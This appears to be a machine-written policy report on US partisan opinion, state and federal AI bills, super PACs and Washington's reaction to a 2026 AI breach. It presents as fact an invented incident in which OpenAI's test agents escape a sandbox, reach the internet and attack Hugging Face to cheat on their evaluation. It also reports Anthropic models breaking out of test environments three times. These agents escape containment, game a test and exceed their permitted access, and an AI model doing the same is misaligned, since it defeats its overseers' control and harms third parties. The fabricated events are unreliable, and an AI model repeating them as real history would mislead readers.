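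Another advocacy group, ARI, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 77 percent supported government testing of advanced AI systems before their release. ARI told respondents that President Trump was considering the plan, which is an elite cue, and reported no results for a version of the question without his name. The poll shows that Republicans would probably accept testing if Trump proposed it, but not what they would think if a Democrat did.

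The parties also differ only modestly on which level of government should act. Annenberg found in the spring that 57 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead, while 15 percent of each preferred the states. More than a quarter of Democrats and more than a third of Republicans weren't sure, so party leaders still have many voters to persuade on preemption.

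### Competition with China

Many Americans want a careful approach to AI and also want to stay ahead of China. Which goal they favor depends heavily on how pollsters describe the choice.

In June 2024, 75 percent of each party preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. The AI Policy Institute sponsored that poll, which described the careful approach as including keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal that is hard to oppose. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found eight in ten voters favored careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group wanted caution, although Republicans were more willing than Democrats to push ahead.

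Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters in March whether the bigger risk was limited regulation or strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the choice of 48 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats. The poll sampled only 1,000 voters, so the 6-point difference is probably within the margin of error, but it is not evidence that Republicans were more worried about China than about light regulation.

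A September Politico poll, quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), found a different pattern. Sixty-three percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. An AP-NORC poll that month also found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important.

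Each poll used a different question, and Politico's included falling behind as a possible result of slowing down. The polls therefore don't establish that Republicans moved from caution to competition in these two years. Voters of both parties may always have wanted caution only as long as it required little sacrifice.

The parties differ more clearly over whether to work with other governments. In a Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats said the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Pew found a similar divide in March 2025, when 54 percent of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to do so.

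### Trust in the government and in AI companies

The largest measured shift was in confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no such confidence. By February 2026, a year into Trump's second term, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats. Republicans went from 16 points more skeptical than Democrats to 13 points less skeptical, a swing of 29 points.

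Most of this probably reflects who was president. Democrats' trust in the CDC on vaccines similarly fell after Trump's appointees changed its advice. A Democrat who says the government can't regulate AI may only mean that Trump won't, and could answer differently after the next presidential election.

Pew's results on companies are harder to explain this way. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years later the gap was 12 points, because Republicans had become more confident and Democrats less. The election had not changed who ran the companies, although voters may have come to associate them with the new administration.

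The Axios Harris Poll, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, found the same change for OpenAI. In 2024 the company scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it scored 12 points higher, according to The Washington Times (2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X grew in the same direction.

Anthropic, another leading AI company, had a gap of only 1 point. It had refused to let the government use its technology for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. This fits the idea that voters judge AI companies partly by their relationship with Trump. But Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, so nobody can tell whether the dispute changed its reputation in either party.

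In a poll covered by the Washington Times, 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans. The newspaper overstated the change when it wrote that Democrats now have almost no favorable view of AI companies. In a December 2025 survey by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, only 18 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats trusted AI companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025).

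### Which party voters trust on AI

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better able to handle it. An NBC News poll that spring found that a third of voters thought both parties were doing a poor job on AI policy, and another 24 percent saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026).

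Polls look more partisan when they don't offer these options. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 84 percent of Republicans chose their own party when asked which would handle AI better, while 13 percent chose the Democrats. Many people who would have preferred "neither" probably chose the party they usually support. The wording may also help explain why Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage in mid-September, about a week before AP-NORC found the parties almost level.

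Party gaps are even larger when a poll question names a politician. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), found that 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would. Annenberg described AI as relatively unpolarized because this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues it tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

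A 65-point gap is still very large, nearly three times the gap on whether the government should regulate more. Many voters have firm views of Trump but not of AI policy. If the debate over AI becomes mainly about him, the parties could divide quickly even if voters learn nothing new about the technology. He is already poorly placed to persuade people outside his party, since 67 percent of all adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI.

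### Data centers

Opinion has changed fastest on data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need to train and run their systems. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to building them nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. The rise was just as large among people who answered both surveys, so a different mix of respondents can't explain it.

Opposition rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans, so the gap shrank slightly while public opinion shifted a long way. Pew's question on excitement and concern showed the opposite pattern between 2023 and 2025. People who live near a proposed site can worry about its noise, water use and electricity demand without a party leader explaining the risk to them.

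The gap was larger in Georgia, where 79 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans opposed more data centers in an October poll of 1,000 likely voters (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The question was about new construction in general, which may matter less to a rural Republican than a site nearby.

*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that big majorities of voters in exit polls from the November midterms opposed data centers in their own communities. A party can still gain from an issue on which most voters agree. An exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, an advocacy group that opposes many of Trump's energy policies, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground races, according to *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). Climate Power had an interest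 in that result, but it is plausible because Democratic supporters were more united against the centers.

### Before and after the July breach

There is little sign that the breach changed public opinion much. Rasmussen asked likely voters the same question before and after it, and the share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 61 percent in March to 64 percent in September. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the change could easily be chance. That poll's public summary gives no figures by party.

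Annenberg finished its summer survey on July 19, before most people could have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack, so its 22-point party gap on regulation is a useful baseline. In Georgia that October, 82 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to companies, a gap of 21 points. The questions were worded differently and one state can't represent the country, but the similar gaps give no reason to think the breach pushed the parties apart on regulation.

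The breach may have widened the party gap over the speed of AI, which AP-NORC put at 22 points in late September. But an earlier Fox News poll had found Democrats more likely than Republicans to say that the use of AI was moving too fast, so the disagreement began before the breach.

Even repeating a question exactly couldn't isolate the effect of one accident. Between July and October, companies disclosed more incidents, industry leaders called for a slowdown, and Trump rejected the idea. A Republican who became more worried after reading about the breach might have become less worried after hearing Trump's response. A pollster could separate these effects by interviewing the same people before and after each event, but only if the events were far enough apart.

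People may still have cared about the breach despite the muted response. In February, about 63 percent of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly, and most of them had no stronger answer to give when the worry became more concrete. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pollsters would learn more by asking what drawbacks people would accept to achieve that, since an accident can make someone willing to accept greater drawbacks without changing whether they are worried.

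### Is concern still shared?

The evidence that both parties share concern about AI comes mainly from poll questions about harm. Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to be more concerned than excited in 2025, and only 5 points apart on AI's effect on the country in the summer of 2026. Republicans also support regulation much more than they would if they simply followed their party's traditional position. As the political scientist Matt Levendusky said of Annenberg's results, concern is bipartisan and the public is waiting to see what politicians will do.

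The best evidence for a growing divide comes from Pew's repeated questions about trust. Republicans became more confident in both the government and AI companies, while Democrats became less confident. The Axios Harris results on OpenAI, from a different pollster and a different kind of question, also suggest a growing divide. The 22-point gap on the speed of AI is large, but without an earlier AP-NORC figure, we can't say how much of it is new.

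The parties' equal levels of concern in 2025 can also be misleading, because Republican concern was falling and Democratic concern was rising. If both trends continued after June 2025, Democrats are now more worried than Republicans. Annenberg's comparison shows no sign of this, but it covers only four months, which is too short to rule out a slow change.

These differences affect which bills can attract votes from both parties. A bill requiring safeguards starts with support from most Democrats and a modest majority of Republicans. A bill to slow AI development in coordination with other governments would start with support from many Democrats but probably fewer than half of Republicans.

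## How lawmakers, the White House and donors divide over AI

Most voters in both parties want more regulation of AI, but politicians decide which rules come to a vote. Their votes, lawsuits and donations are better evidence of how divided they are than their speeches. The most lopsided vote came on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill.

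### The 99–1 vote

The House had already passed the AI moratorium as part of Trump's tax bill. The moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* describes a compromise she reached with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed during an all-night voting session, and Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in sponsoring the amendment to remove the moratorium.

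The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed. Cruz voted to remove the measure he had championed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, as MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reported. With all 47 Democrats opposed, four of the 53 Republicans were enough to defeat the moratorium, and the other 49 then had little to gain by voting to keep it. The result is therefore consistent with anywhere from 4 to 52 committed Republican opponents, and The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) described only a handful.

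Republican governors were more clearly opposed. Most of them signed a letter against the moratorium, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a press secretary in Trump's first term, led the effort. Governors had a practical reason to object, because the moratorium would have taken power from their states.

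### The White House tries again

In November 2025 Trump asked House Republicans to include a ban on state AI laws in the annual defense bill, or to pass one separately. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, was considering the idea. That attempt failed too. Republican leaders then hoped to attach preemption of state AI laws to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

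Trump also acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organization, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

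Lawsuits can influence a state before any judge rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, while the cases were undecided, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice when they use AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The administration got a weaker law without winning in court, though the state may have had other reasons for the change.

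In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national AI standard and argued that states shouldn't regulate AI development because development crosses state lines. But the administration would let states keep enforcing general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This exception addresses part of Blackburn's objection to the 2025 moratorium.

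### What the states passed

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The laws mainly require large developers to disclose information about severe risks and safety incidents. Only the Illinois law requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

| State | Party in control | AI measure | Outcome |
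|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democrats | SB 53 | Became law |
| New York | Democrats | RAISE Act | Became law |
| Illinois | Democrats | SB 315 | Became law |
| Connecticut | Democrats | SB 5 | Became law despite an industry request for a veto |
| Colorado | Democrats | 2024 AI Act | Replaced in 2026 |
| Utah | Republicans | HB 286 | Died in the state Senate |

The party divide in this table may be less simple than it looks, because Democrats could pass the first five measures without any Republican votes. Those laws are therefore weak evidence of what Republican legislators would accept, and Utah's bill is a better test.

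Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, wrote HB 286. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have required child protection plans from companies whose chatbots reached many minors, and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill then died in the Senate. Fiefia ran for the state Senate. In June he defeated a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, in the primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported.

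The White House's opposition clearly didn't ruin Fiefia with Republican voters in Utah, though they may have preferred him in the primary for reasons unrelated to HB 286. He plans to reintroduce the bill next session, and may then learn whether his colleagues objected to the bill itself or only to a quarrel with the president.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft would have overridden for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

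A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the same six members introduced on July 23. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Larger developers have more duties:

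| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million, AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year |
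| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, AI spending of at least $10 billion | Give a government-licensed verification organization continuous access to assess the company's safeguards |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would have to help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

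A verification organization would check whether a developer had reduced these risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. This standard leaves a lot to judgment. A model with a small chance of killing thousands of people could pass if someone expected it to cure enough diseases.

If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could order the company to stop developing or using the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office.

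### A ceiling or a floor

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits and reporting incidents. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

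The June draft would have limited preemption to three years, and people still mistakenly attribute that limit to the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), for example, Fiefia criticizes a three-year provision in the bill and says that "three years is a lifetime in AI." The bill's preemption clause has no expiry date, though it would override fewer kinds of state law than the June draft.

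On November 19, after Democrats had won control of the next Congress, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, but not weaker ones. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while one state required a report within 3 days and another allowed 30. The original bill would override both state rules, while Trahan's new version would override only the 30-day one.

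Under a federal floor, some state laws would be harder to classify. If a state required stricter audits than the federal government but accepted slower reporting, a court would have to decide whether the state's law was more protective as a whole or only in part. A floor also gives companies less of the uniformity they wanted.

Trahan's outline would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes by December 1 and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

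In July both had praised the idea of a single national standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Trahan as saying the bill would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on." The election probably explains part of her change of position. She no longer needs a Republican partner to get a bill through the House, and many Democrats disliked preemption from the start.

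### Agreeing about danger, disagreeing about preemption

Many opponents of the original plan take the danger of AI very seriously. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a paper by a legal researcher, calls the June draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but concludes that it would do more harm than good because it preempts state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake."

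Carson and Bullock want most of the federal duties but don't trust Congress to keep them up to date, so they want California to be able to act if federal rules turn out to be too weak. This is different from solution aversion, because they haven't come to doubt the danger out of dislike for the remedy. Someone equally worried about AI could still support the original bill, because most states have no frontier AI law.

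People can also want preemption without wanting strict federal rules. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The order Trump signed days before the June draft set up only voluntary reviews of new models.

The industry's argument is mainly about cost. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's president also argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small companies. That argument is reasonable for AI laws in general but less so for the FRONTIER Act, since few small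 companies can afford to train a model of the size it covers.

Preemption has opponents in both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Among Democrats, Ted Lieu of California and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said Trahan's June draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue," according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

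The duties themselves are less disputed. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. Congress could probably pass those requirements more easily if it did not override state laws, but the developers would then lose their main reason to support a bill.

### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI in the 2026 midterms, each with one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it directly to candidates.

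| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
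| Republicans it backed | Darline Graham, Byron Donalds | Celeste Maloy |
| Democrats it backed | Ben McAdams, Jimmy Panetta | Alex Bores, Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel |

The spending totals and win counts come from NDTV Profit. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker that counted only $79 million from AI super PACs. The tracker covered only House and Senate seats, which may explain part of the difference, since Leading the Future also spent on the Florida governor's race.

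Leading the Future won a much larger share of its races, but it gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. Its most competitive general-election race was for the Senate in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Groups linked to the network spent more than $4 million supporting Graham, the Republican candidate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her.

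The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. The industry network Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Other candidates also disappointed the donors who had helped them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, but he came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders opposed. McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates the network helped most, now wants federal guardrails for AI. Public First, meanwhile, supported Wiener and Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado and are joining the House.

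The network can lose most close races and still influence legislation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A few dozen grateful members are too few to pass a law, but they may be able to block or weaken one.

### Data centers and the midterms

Voters who had no opinion on preemption could still object to a data center near their homes. Stan reports that voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning requirements. The institute favors light regulation, but these are fair reasons not to treat the results as a national vote.

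Democrats used the issue against Republican incumbents. Sherrod Brown, who had sponsored the rail safety bill, won back a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that both campaigned on voters' unease about data centers. Technology donors had mostly supported Republicans, which helped the two Democrats. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Musk spent roughly $224 million in Texas alone.

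Democrats will have majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. More states could therefore pass laws like California's before Congress decides whether to preempt them.

AI probably contributed to these victories but didn't cause most of them. The Cato Institute cites polls in which fewer than 1 percent of voters named AI and data centers as their most important issue, well behind the economy. More than half of Ohio voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, and those voters were more likely to choose Democrats. But people who had already decided to vote against Republicans may also have been more willing to cite data centers as a reason.

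### Between the parties or within them?

There is good evidence that AI is dividing the parties. Senate Democrats were united against the 2025 moratorium, and later attempts to restrain state laws came from the White House or Republican leaders, except for the proposals that Trahan and two other Democrats joined. The strictest state laws come from Democratic states. Democrats also have an electoral reason to keep the issue partisan, since running against technology companies seemed to work in the midterms.

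Both parties are also divided internally. The White House has fought Republican governors, a Utah legislator and members of Congress such as Roy. Democrats disagreed over Trahan's draft, and Polis replaced a law that other Democrats had promoted. They also haven't agreed on who should handle AI in the new House. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

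Members of both parties also still work together. More than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, with Democratic and Republican co-chairs. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support using the defense bill to limit AI chip sales to China. Trump had loosened limits on those sales a year earlier, so Republicans in Congress are again disagreeing with him.

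So far, divisions within the parties explain more of what has happened to AI bills than divisions between them. If Republicans had been united behind preemption in July 2025, the moratorium would have survived Democrats' opposition, because the budget bill needed only a simple majority. Utah's bill died in a Republican-controlled legislature, and the FRONTIER Act met resistance from Democrats before Republicans had to vote on it.

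This could change in January. Trahan can pass a stricter bill in the House with Democratic votes alone, and many of her colleagues will want her to. But the 56 Democratic senators need four Republican votes for cloture. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Republicans who accept the safety duties but want a single national standard could provide some of those votes, but they would have less reason to support a bill written without Obernolte.

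## How Washington responded to the 2026 AI agent breaches

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Congress already had a draft AI safety bill with sponsors from both parties. After the breach, members of both parties and the heads of several large AI companies called for new rules. By early December, Congress still hadn't passed an AI safety law. President Trump had called the warnings about AI a hoax, then signed a voluntary accord with the companies.

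### The first eight weeks

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had escaped from a closed computer environment and reached the internet, and they attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. METR, which evaluates AI models, later counted about 1,200 agents in the test, about 700 of which joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic reported that its models had also broken out of test environments and accessed other systems three times. Meta also disclosed incidents.

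Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled a bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into their most powerful models. It would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The FRONTIER Act came out the same day, but its sponsors had drafted its safety rules before the breach.

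Dozens of public-interest groups and academics then asked Congress to investigate. They blamed OpenAI's choices in designing the test and containing the agents. Most of the groups that FedScoop named lean left, and FedScoop doubted that a Republican Congress would take their advice. Congress was also away for much of August.

The issue returned on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive,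 Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed.

### The Senate talks

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating the most promising bill in private. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce it the following week.

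LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for them. If so, one researcher's warning did more to motivate senators than a real attack did. But the resignation came just as Congress returned from its summer break, and the negotiators already had the breach in mind. Thune and Klobuchar had also worked on an AI bill in the previous Congress.

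A draft by US Senate negotiators would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge that decision in court. In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons (Reuters, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

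Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations and publicly criticized their direction. She opposed a light-touch law and didn't want Congress to override state laws with a weak federal standard. Klobuchar could not assume that other Democrats would accept a deal that Cantwell rejected.

The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the parties had not agreed on the bill.

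Other members were promoting quite different remedies:

| Sponsors | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch that only the company controls |
| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Create a duty to prevent catastrophic risks and override some state laws |
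| Sanders (I) and Casar (D) | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator sets rules |

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his bill on September 16 by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger, but Kennedy rejected the idea because he thought another study would only cause delay.

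### "Hoax" and "guardrails"

On September 14, Trump responded to the industry's warnings with six social media posts. He called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax and compared it with the Russia investigation, his two impeachments and what he calls the global warming scam. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reported that he also accused Democrats of promoting fears about AI.

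In another post, Trump wrote that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*, he said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies and that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing bad things. So he claimed that AI companies needed restraining, but he wanted to do it himself without a new law. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took his comments to mean he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules.

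Trump was suspicious of the companies' motives. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's chief of staff after the 2008 financial crisis, also said he had never seen an industry ask for oversight. He thought the companies' request made Congress's inaction harder to excuse.

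Speaker Mike Johnson mostly followed the president. He said on CNN that Congress was "less qualified" than the industry to write the rules, and two days later he said that companies could police themselves. He also tried to narrow Trump's claim, telling reporters that the hoax was the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. A person can reject that prediction and still want rules to prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face. But Trump's supporters were more likely to see the president's posts than Johnson's explanation.

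Ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. The members called the incidents "warning shots" and noted that OpenAI hadn't known about its agents' attack for roughly a week. The letter became public on September 16. Johnson canceled the next day's votes, so the House began its election recess a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

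### The September accord and the wait for January

On September 29, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord left room for future regulation but relied mainly on voluntary steps, such as having internal and outside auditors assess safety (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

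Both the accord and the FRONTIER Act include outside audits, but a company can abandon the accord without breaking any law. The accord may also have made legislation seem less urgent to undecided members of Congress, much as the railroads' voluntary safety measures did after the East Palestine derailment. This is an inference, since Congress had already left most of its AI bills unfinished when Trump signed the accord.

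After Democrats won both chambers in November, they began arguing about how to organize their work on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee, and Van Hollen supported a joint one with the House. Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, but hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risks. On December 1, Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer has promised an ambitious AI agenda for January but hasn't said whether he wants a new committee.

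In early December, lawmakers still disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. Several Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development, and Sanders wanted Congress to treat AI as a national emergency.

### No rally, and mixed signals

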